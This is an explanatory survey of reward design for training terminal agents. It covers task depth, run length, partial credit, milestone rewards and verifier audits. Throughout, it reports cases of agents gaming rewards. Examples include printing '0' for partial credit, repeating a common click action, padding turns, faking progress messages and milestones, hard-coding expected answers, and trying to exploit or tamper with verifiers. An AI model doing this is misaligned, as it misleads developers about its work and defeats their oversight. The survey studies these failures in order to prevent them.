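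Nobody can test every strategy, so Huang and colleagues estimated depth by experiment. They told an agent that it had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns and stopped it at that limit. The estimate is the smallest limit under which either of two models passed the task. They did this for 734 tasks from six existing collections and 105 new tasks of their own. The table covers only tasks that one of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, could solve without a limit.

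| Collection | Solved tasks | Median turns without a limit | Median depth | Passed within 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax | 94 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| RST, the source of T1's graded tasks | 58 | 7 | 2 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Huang and colleagues' own tasks | 54 | 45 | 40 | 0% |

Across the four collections of automatically generated tasks, 94% of the solved tasks passed within three turns. In Tmax and one other collection, nearly nine in ten passed in one turn, so the agent wrote every command before reading any output. Without a turn limit, the same models took several times as many turns. Most of the extra turns came from the models' usual way of working, such as inspecting the environment before acting.

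Turn counts also did not predict difficulty. Among solved tasks from the two human-curated collections, Huang and colleagues found that deeper tasks had lower pass rates for other models, even after controlling for the amount of work (a correlation of −0.31). After controlling for depth, the number of turns had almost no correlation with the pass rate (+0.06).

This weakens the link between turns and persistence for T1. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where most of the solved tasks need at most three turns, so the tasks did not require most of the 94.4-turn average. The T1 runs also differed in the depth of their training data, because the pass/fail run trained on Tmax, which the depth study found to be the shallower of the two sources.

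These estimates leave out tasks that no model solves. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 58 of the 200 tasks sampled from RST, and the other 142 may be deeper. An agent that can pass a task in one turn may also be right to take more, because it finds its mistakes by reading the output.

Measuring time instead of turns doesn't solve the problem. In version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, MiniMax M3 averaged 23 seconds per step and needed a median of 218 steps to solve a task. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 averaged 141 seconds per step and needed a median of 58, so it could work for longer despite taking fewer steps.

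The agent's actions during its turns are more informative. Li and colleagues found that runs with more file editing tended to score higher, and runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower. But among the 800 runs that failed after using all three hours, these patterns didn't reliably distinguish the runs that had made more progress. Running the verifier at intervals directly shows whether an agent is still getting closer to a solution.

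### Continuing past a working solution

An agent can also learn to work too long. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 59,407 completed runs by a stronger model. Each version trained on only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each run, then made eight attempts at every task in the first Terminal-Bench. The table gives each version's successful attempts in total and on three individual tasks.

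| Length of the examples | All tasks | Repair a web scraper | Edit a file in a terminal editor | Modernize a Fortran build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The model trained on the shortest examples often stopped too early. On the web scraper, it found the bug but labelled it acceptable behaviour, or it corrected the final report and left the faulty data unchanged. This may be because its training examples included the end of a run only when the whole run fitted into 4,000 tokens, so many showed how to finish quickly and few showed how to recover from a failure late in a task.

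With the longest examples, the model became better at recovering from errors. Successes rose from two to seven on the Fortran build, which has to fail before the agent can repair it. But the same persistence led to failures on the web scraper. In several failed attempts, the agent wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and kept making corrections until it broke the script or ran out of turns. On the editor task, runs averaged 23.1 turns with the longest examples and 13.0 with the 8,000-token ones, but the agent succeeded more often with the 8,000-token examples.

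A difference of one or two successes in eight attempts can easily be due to chance, and the web-scraper results don't fall steadily as the examples get longer. The overall pattern is more reliable. Total successes stopped rising at 12,000 tokens, while the average successful run grew from 10.8 turns to 12.7.

Dang and colleagues got better results by training in two stages. They continued training the 8,000-token model on the longer examples, using only the three quarters whose later parts were already most probable under the model. This raised total successes to 126. Using all the longer examples gave 123, so most of the improvement came from training in two stages rather than from the selection. Performance on the editor task got worse, with one success in eight.

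None of these models learned from a reward. Imitation training makes the agent copy how long its teacher worked, but it doesn't compare an attempt that stopped at a working script with one that continued and broke it. Training with either pass/fail rewards or partial credit would make that comparison, as long as the checks cover what the agent broke and some of the sampled runs stopped in time.

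## Which rewards lead to padding, fake milestones and other false progress?

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The agent earned points by hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race.

Language-model agents find similar shortcuts. Partial credit has led models to submit worthless answers that meet an easy condition, and milestone credit has led them to fake progress. Pass/fail reward gives no credit for either, but an agent can still earn it by getting the verifier to accept a task it hasn't completed.

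### Partial credit for worthless answers

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve competitive-programming problems in Lua, a scripting language that is rare in training data. Normally, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In two extra training runs, a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2.

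| Reward used in training | LiveCodeBench problems solved | Held-out Codeforces problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| 0.2 for code that runs, first training run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| 0.2 for code that runs, second training run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from correct programs. The models often called their answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

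All three models still beat the untrained one, which solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The gap on that benchmark may also be partly due to chance, because two other pass/fail runs with the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The gap on the 105 held-out Codeforces problems is about 10 to 12 problems, which is more convincing.

A small reward for wrong answers is enough to cause this. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem 10% of the time, gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and crashes otherwise. If a wrong answer earns 0.2, the attempt earns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18 on average, while a program that prints "0" always earns 0.2. GRPO also magnifies the difference in reward when no program in the group is correct. If 31 programs crash and one prints "0", that one gets an advantage of +5.6, the same as a lone correct program would get under pass/fail reward.

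Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, which the models could see, but the models tended to write the expected answers into their programs. The researchers went back to pass/fail reward, which worked even in languages where the model started with a success rate as low as 0.09%. Learning from such rare successes is practical with short programs because a single training run can test 150,000 of them, but a developer can't run a multi-hour task that often.

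Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *WorkForceAgent-R1*, report a similar failure in models trained to operate office software in a web browser. In each training example, the model saw a page and the earlier actions and had to choose only the next action. One version of the reward gave credit for how closely the text of the chosen action matched that of the correct one. The average reward quickly rose to about 0.6 and then swung widely, while the model's responses shrank to almost nothing. The model had learned to repeat the most common action, `click('a324')`. That text shares nine of its 13 characters with `click('b107')`, for example, although the two click different buttons.

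A second version required the right type of action but still gave credit for details that were only similar to the correct ones, such as the button's label. The model then kept producing actions after its answer should have ended.

Zhuang and colleagues adopted a reward that gives 1 for an exact match. Training with it was more stable and produced a better model. The reward still gives partial credit of 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.1 for the right type of action with the wrong details, and it subtracts 0.9 for text after the end of the action. A model that clicks the wrong button can therefore earn at most 0.2.

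The same amount of partial credit caused trouble in the Lua experiment, probably because correct programs were rare there. The web models were first trained on demonstrations, so they could earn the full reward more often. The risk from partial credit depends on how much a worthless answer earns compared with a genuine attempt, so it is higher for weak models, whose genuine attempts earn little.

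### Milestones an agent can fake

In the Kaggle experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, failed programs earned credit for the progress messages they printed. If the agent wrote these messages itself, it could print "loaded data" without loading anything. Yang and colleagues therefore had a frozen copy of the model insert the messages. Training never updates this copy, so it can't learn from the reward to put messages in the wrong places.

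The agent may be able to get around this protection, because credit comes from a pattern search over the program's output, which could match a suitable line even if the agent wrote the print statement. The scale of the rewards is a second protection, because a failed program that faked every stage would still score far below a valid submission. Average task scores also rose faster with the messages, so the agents were not merely collecting them. But the experiments didn't test a version in which the agent inserted its own messages, so they don't show how much the separation contributed.

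*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for completing the stages of a plan. The agent first explores the task and writes the plan. A language model translates the plan into formal conditions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and later assigns each turn of the run to a stage. Code checks some of the conditions, and a judge model decides the rest. If a stage meets its goal, every turn assigned to it earns credit.

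The main weakness is that the judge can be fooled. If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix a bug, an agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything, and the judge may count those runs as attempts.

Wang and colleagues guard against this with six rules that code can check. A turn loses reward if it:

- runs the same command for the third time in a row;
- does nothing or only waits;
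- uses a shell command only to print fixed text;
- runs a script that only prints fixed text;
- contains no action, unless it is the last turn;
- repeats a command within a stage although nothing has changed since.

Obeying the rules earns nothing, so the agent can't collect credit from the guard itself. The table shows the reward for each turn.

| Turn | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| In a stage that met its goal | 1.5 | −0.8 |
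| In a stage that missed its goal | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Breaks a rule, in a stage that met its goal | −1 | −1 |
| Breaks a rule, in a stage that missed its goal | −1 | −1.2 |

These rewards apply only when none or at least 75% of a task's runs succeeded. Otherwise, each turn gets +1 or −1 based on the result of its run.

Stage credit is small enough that a turn in a failed run never earns more than a turn in a successful run, unless the turn in the successful run breaks a rule. But when every run fails, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, cancels the effect of the small weight. If half of the turns in a stage earn −0.8 and half earn −1.2, their advantages are +1 and −1. A turn that breaks a rule and earns −1 then has an advantage of about 0. In such a group, the guard removes the credit for a staged retry but doesn't discourage it.

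Wang and colleagues tested the guard by training a 9-billion-parameter model on software issues for 30 steps with and without it. The untrained model solved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training raised this to 56.0% with the guard and 49.4% without it. The unguarded agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the guarded one. It printed placeholder text and reran commands that only read files, which filled its context without helping to solve the task. This behaviour almost disappeared with the guard.

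Each result comes from a single training run. Even without the guard, the agent improved by 5.4 points, so it learned something useful from stage credit as well as learning to pad. With pass/fail rewards under otherwise similar conditions, the agent improved for 15 steps but had fallen back to roughly its starting level by step 20.

Rules like these catch only the kinds of padding their designers anticipated. They can also penalise honest work. On a multi-hour task, an agent may have to wait for a build to finish, and it loses reward for any turn it spends only waiting.

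A badly chosen condition can also create a fake milestone. In one test task, the agent had to write search-and-replace rules that turn a chess position into all the legal positions after the next move. One stage required the file of rules to stay below a size limit. The untrained model earned credit for this stage with a file that met the limit but turned every position into an empty line. The guard flagged nothing in this run.

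Later versions of the model earned more stage credit on the chess task, and here the credit mostly reflected real improvement. Before training, the model met two of eight stage goals. At training step 40, it met four of seven, and its program could generate special moves such as castling but still passed only one of the four final tests. At step 120, the model met all five stage goals and its program passed all four tests.

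Because the agent writes its own plan, it might learn to plan stages that are easy to complete. Training removes the direct incentive for this by rewarding the planning turns only for the final result.

### Runs that keep growing

T1's reward depends on how many checks pass, with no penalty for extra turns. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues at Tencent saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably. They attribute this to the reward, since an agent can get a higher reward by prolonging a run until it passes more checks.

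Training may reinforce padding along with the extra turns that make real progress by passing more checks, so both can become more common. Suppose a critic predicts a final reward of 0.30 for an unfinished migration. The agent rereads files for ten turns and then repairs the connection code, and the run ends with a reward of 0.50. If the prediction stays at 0.30 while the agent rereads files, each of those ten turns has an advantage of +0.20, the same as the turn that made the repair.

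Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), also at Tencent, interpret similar growth more favourably in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 37,484 generated tasks, using the verifier's score with some additional shaping. The average run stayed at 19 to 20 turns for about 30 training steps, then grew to more than 30 turns. Average reward rose from about 0.11 to above 0.14, and the researchers conclude that the agent learned to work longer and pass more checks.

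The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also rose, from 41.2% to 49.4%, so the agent became more capable. But the turns grew by more than half while the reward grew by only about a quarter, and the agent took more turns than before for each additional bit of reward. Padding could explain this, but so could checks that get harder later in a task.

Yang and colleagues at Tencent also tried an additive penalty, which subtracts an amount for length from the reward, but they report that runs grew past 50 turns without levelling off. The penalty may have been too weak to stop growth already under way. If a check is worth 0.05 and each turn loses the agent 0.001, passing one more check makes up for as many as 50 extra turns. At 0.01 per turn, it makes up for only five. Many checks take more than five turns to pass, so the stronger penalty would give the agent a reason to hand back unfinished work.

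The researchers trained the final 122-billion-parameter model without a length penalty and monitored the number of turns instead. The average levelled off at about 21 turns. The same kind of reward led to runaway growth in one set of experiments but not in another, and the researchers did not isolate the reason.

One recommendation is to check what the agent remembers and repeats before changing the reward. For instance, when agents repeated work because the summaries of their history had failed, a length penalty wouldn't have helped.

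### Pass/fail rewards can be gamed too

Under pass/fail reward, an agent gains nothing by submitting a draft or printing a progress message, but it gains the full reward if it fools the verifier. If half of the billing checks pass, fooling the verifier raises the agent's reward by 1 under pass/fail and by 0.5 under partial credit.

Rewarding only the final result can also lead an agent to a shortcut that its developer didn't intend. In one of the Kaggle tasks, Yang and colleagues wanted the agent to train a model that finds the phrase expressing a tweet's sentiment. With only the score on the test data as a reward, the agent skipped machine learning. It wrote a program that used the scoring formula to search each test tweet for a phrase. (The score was graded, but the agent received it only for the finished result.)

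*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,300 runs by 13 combinations of models and agent software. In 13.8% of the runs, or about 180, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the verifier to bypass the intended work. These attempts didn't necessarily earn a pass. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks.

The benchmark uses pass/fail scoring, but the audit covered finished models from several developers, so it can't show whether pass/fail training made such attempts more likely.

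### Hidden checks

All three kinds of reward depend on the verifier. Desai and colleagues cite an analysis of five major terminal benchmarks in which over 15% of the tasks had verifiers that an agent could exploit.

Hidden tests prevent a common form of cheating, in which an agent writes the expected answers into its program. But engineers normally test their work as they go, and Desai and colleagues argue that without such feedback on a long task, the instructions may have to become excessively specific. Most of their tasks therefore give the agent some tests to use freely and reserve stricter ones for the final score.

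The hidden tests vary by task. Some use inputs the agent hasn't seen. Others measure a program's speed only after it passes the correctness tests, so a fast program that gives wrong answers fails. On four tasks that involve building a product such as a spreadsheet, a second agent also operates the product's interface. The run gets the lower of the two scores, so working code can't make up for a broken interface.

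A developer should hide test cases but not requirements. If the billing verifier requires a certain date format that the instruction never mentions, the agent loses reward for something it couldn't have known. Li and colleagues accept a generated task only if the agent can learn every tested requirement from the instruction or the files.

The opposite problem is a requirement with no test, which an agent can ignore without losing reward under pass/fail, partial-credit or milestone schemes. In the first round of generated tasks, the checks covered a median of 42% of the requirements in the instruction. The median rose to 57% by the fifteenth round.

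### Auditing tasks before training

Developers can look for such gaps before training begins. For T1, Yang and colleagues had a language model score tasks on eight criteria. The fit between the instruction and the verifier had the largest weight, at 20%, and the fairness and coverage of the checks together made up 25%. The audit rejected a task outright if it had hidden requirements, leaked tests, allowed a shortcut to the solution or used a verifier too weak to confirm the goal.

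In the first full review, the model accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline. The researchers then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited those tasks again. Repairing instructions can remove a hidden requirement but can't strengthen a weak verifier.

There is little evidence on how much the audit helped. After 70 steps, the model trained on the audited tasks solved 61.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the one trained on the larger, unfiltered set solved 59.9%. The difference is less than two tasks, and the scores don't measure how often either model gamed its reward.

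An audit also can't stop an agent from tampering with the verifier during a run. T1's verifier runs in the sandbox the agent controls, and Yang and colleagues had no software to detect changes to the verifier. They list read-only test files and verifier integrity checks as next steps.

Desai and colleagues audit tasks by running agents on them. The reference solution has to pass, and an agent that does nothing has to fail. Reviewers usually inspect about three trial runs per task to tell an agent's mistakes from faults in the task. Another agent searches for ways to pass without doing the work, and the researchers revise any task where it succeeds.

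Agents still attempted shortcuts on the tasks that passed this review. But in training with pass/fail reward, a shortcut that the verifier catches gets zero reward, so the update doesn't reinforce it. The review helps most by preventing shortcuts from succeeding, because the only success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 whether or not it is genuine.

### Paying for milestones only after success

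Gated Reward Accumulation (G-RA) gives milestone credit only if the run succeeds in the end, so an agent that prints "migration complete" and stops before finishing the work earns nothing for the message. This rule is similar to the gate that protects existing features, but it applies only to the milestone part of the reward.

When only successful runs earn milestone credit, a failed run's reward no longer reflects its progress. If training compares the total rewards of eight runs, milestone credit affects the update only when at least two of them succeed. If none succeed, every total is zero. If exactly one succeeds, GRPO's rescaling gives that run an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, however many milestones the successful run reached.

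The table shows how often each case occurs in a group of eight independent runs.

| Chance that one run succeeds | No success | One success | Two or more, so milestone credit can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 7% | 0.3% |

The rule therefore removes most of the benefit on hard tasks, where developers need intermediate credit most. It is more useful on easier tasks. When all eight runs succeed, for example, pass/fail reward gives no signal, but differences in milestone credit still can. (If training credits milestones to particular turns, they can also matter in a lone success, because the turns that reached them can get larger advantages than detours.)

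G-RA also doesn't prevent padding in successful runs. If completing the migration earns 1 and each milestone earns 0.05, an agent that reaches three unnecessary milestones on the way earns 0.15 more than one that goes straight to the solution. The developer can avoid this by limiting credit to milestones that every solution needs.

Other methods keep some signal from failed runs by giving them a small amount of credit. Lean4AgenticRL gives stage credit a weight of 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones. In SWE-MILE, which deals with software issues, failed runs keep their progress credit, but the total is limited to 0.25, a quarter of the reward for success. Potential-based shaping with a reset takes back all progress credit from failed runs, so it is as strict towards them as G-RA.

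### Evidence in the final state and credit for activity

Agents often print progress messages and rerun tests while doing real work, but they can also do both without doing that work. A check of the final state inspects what the agent has left behind, such as whether an invoice saved through the new library reads back correctly. The result doesn't depend on how many commands the agent ran or what it reported.

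Evidence from the final state also has to be specific to the task. In the Lua experiment, the programs that earned partial credit did run without errors, but a program that prints "0" runs without errors on every problem. The size limit in the chess task had the same weakness, because a file of useless rules can be small. A developer can find such conditions before training by checking whether an empty submission or a fixed answer earns credit. If either does, an agent that learns to submit it will earn credit too.

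Some useful activity doesn't change the final state. An agent may test whether a billing service recovers from a dropped connection, find that it does, and change nothing. A final-state check can't distinguish this run from one where the agent never ran the test. If such testing helps agents succeed, training on final results can reinforce it over many runs, but the signal is weak.

Credit for activity can help if it is small and the agent can't earn it repeatedly. SWE-MILE's credit for finding the relevant files meets both conditions. It slightly raised the success rate without lengthening the runs, so there is no sign that the agent padded them by opening files.

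Developers can often base larger rewards on a test of the system's state instead of a sign of activity. For example, an agent can print "connection restored" even when the connection is still down. If the check itself drops the connection and then reads back an invoice, the agent gets credit only if the service has recovered.
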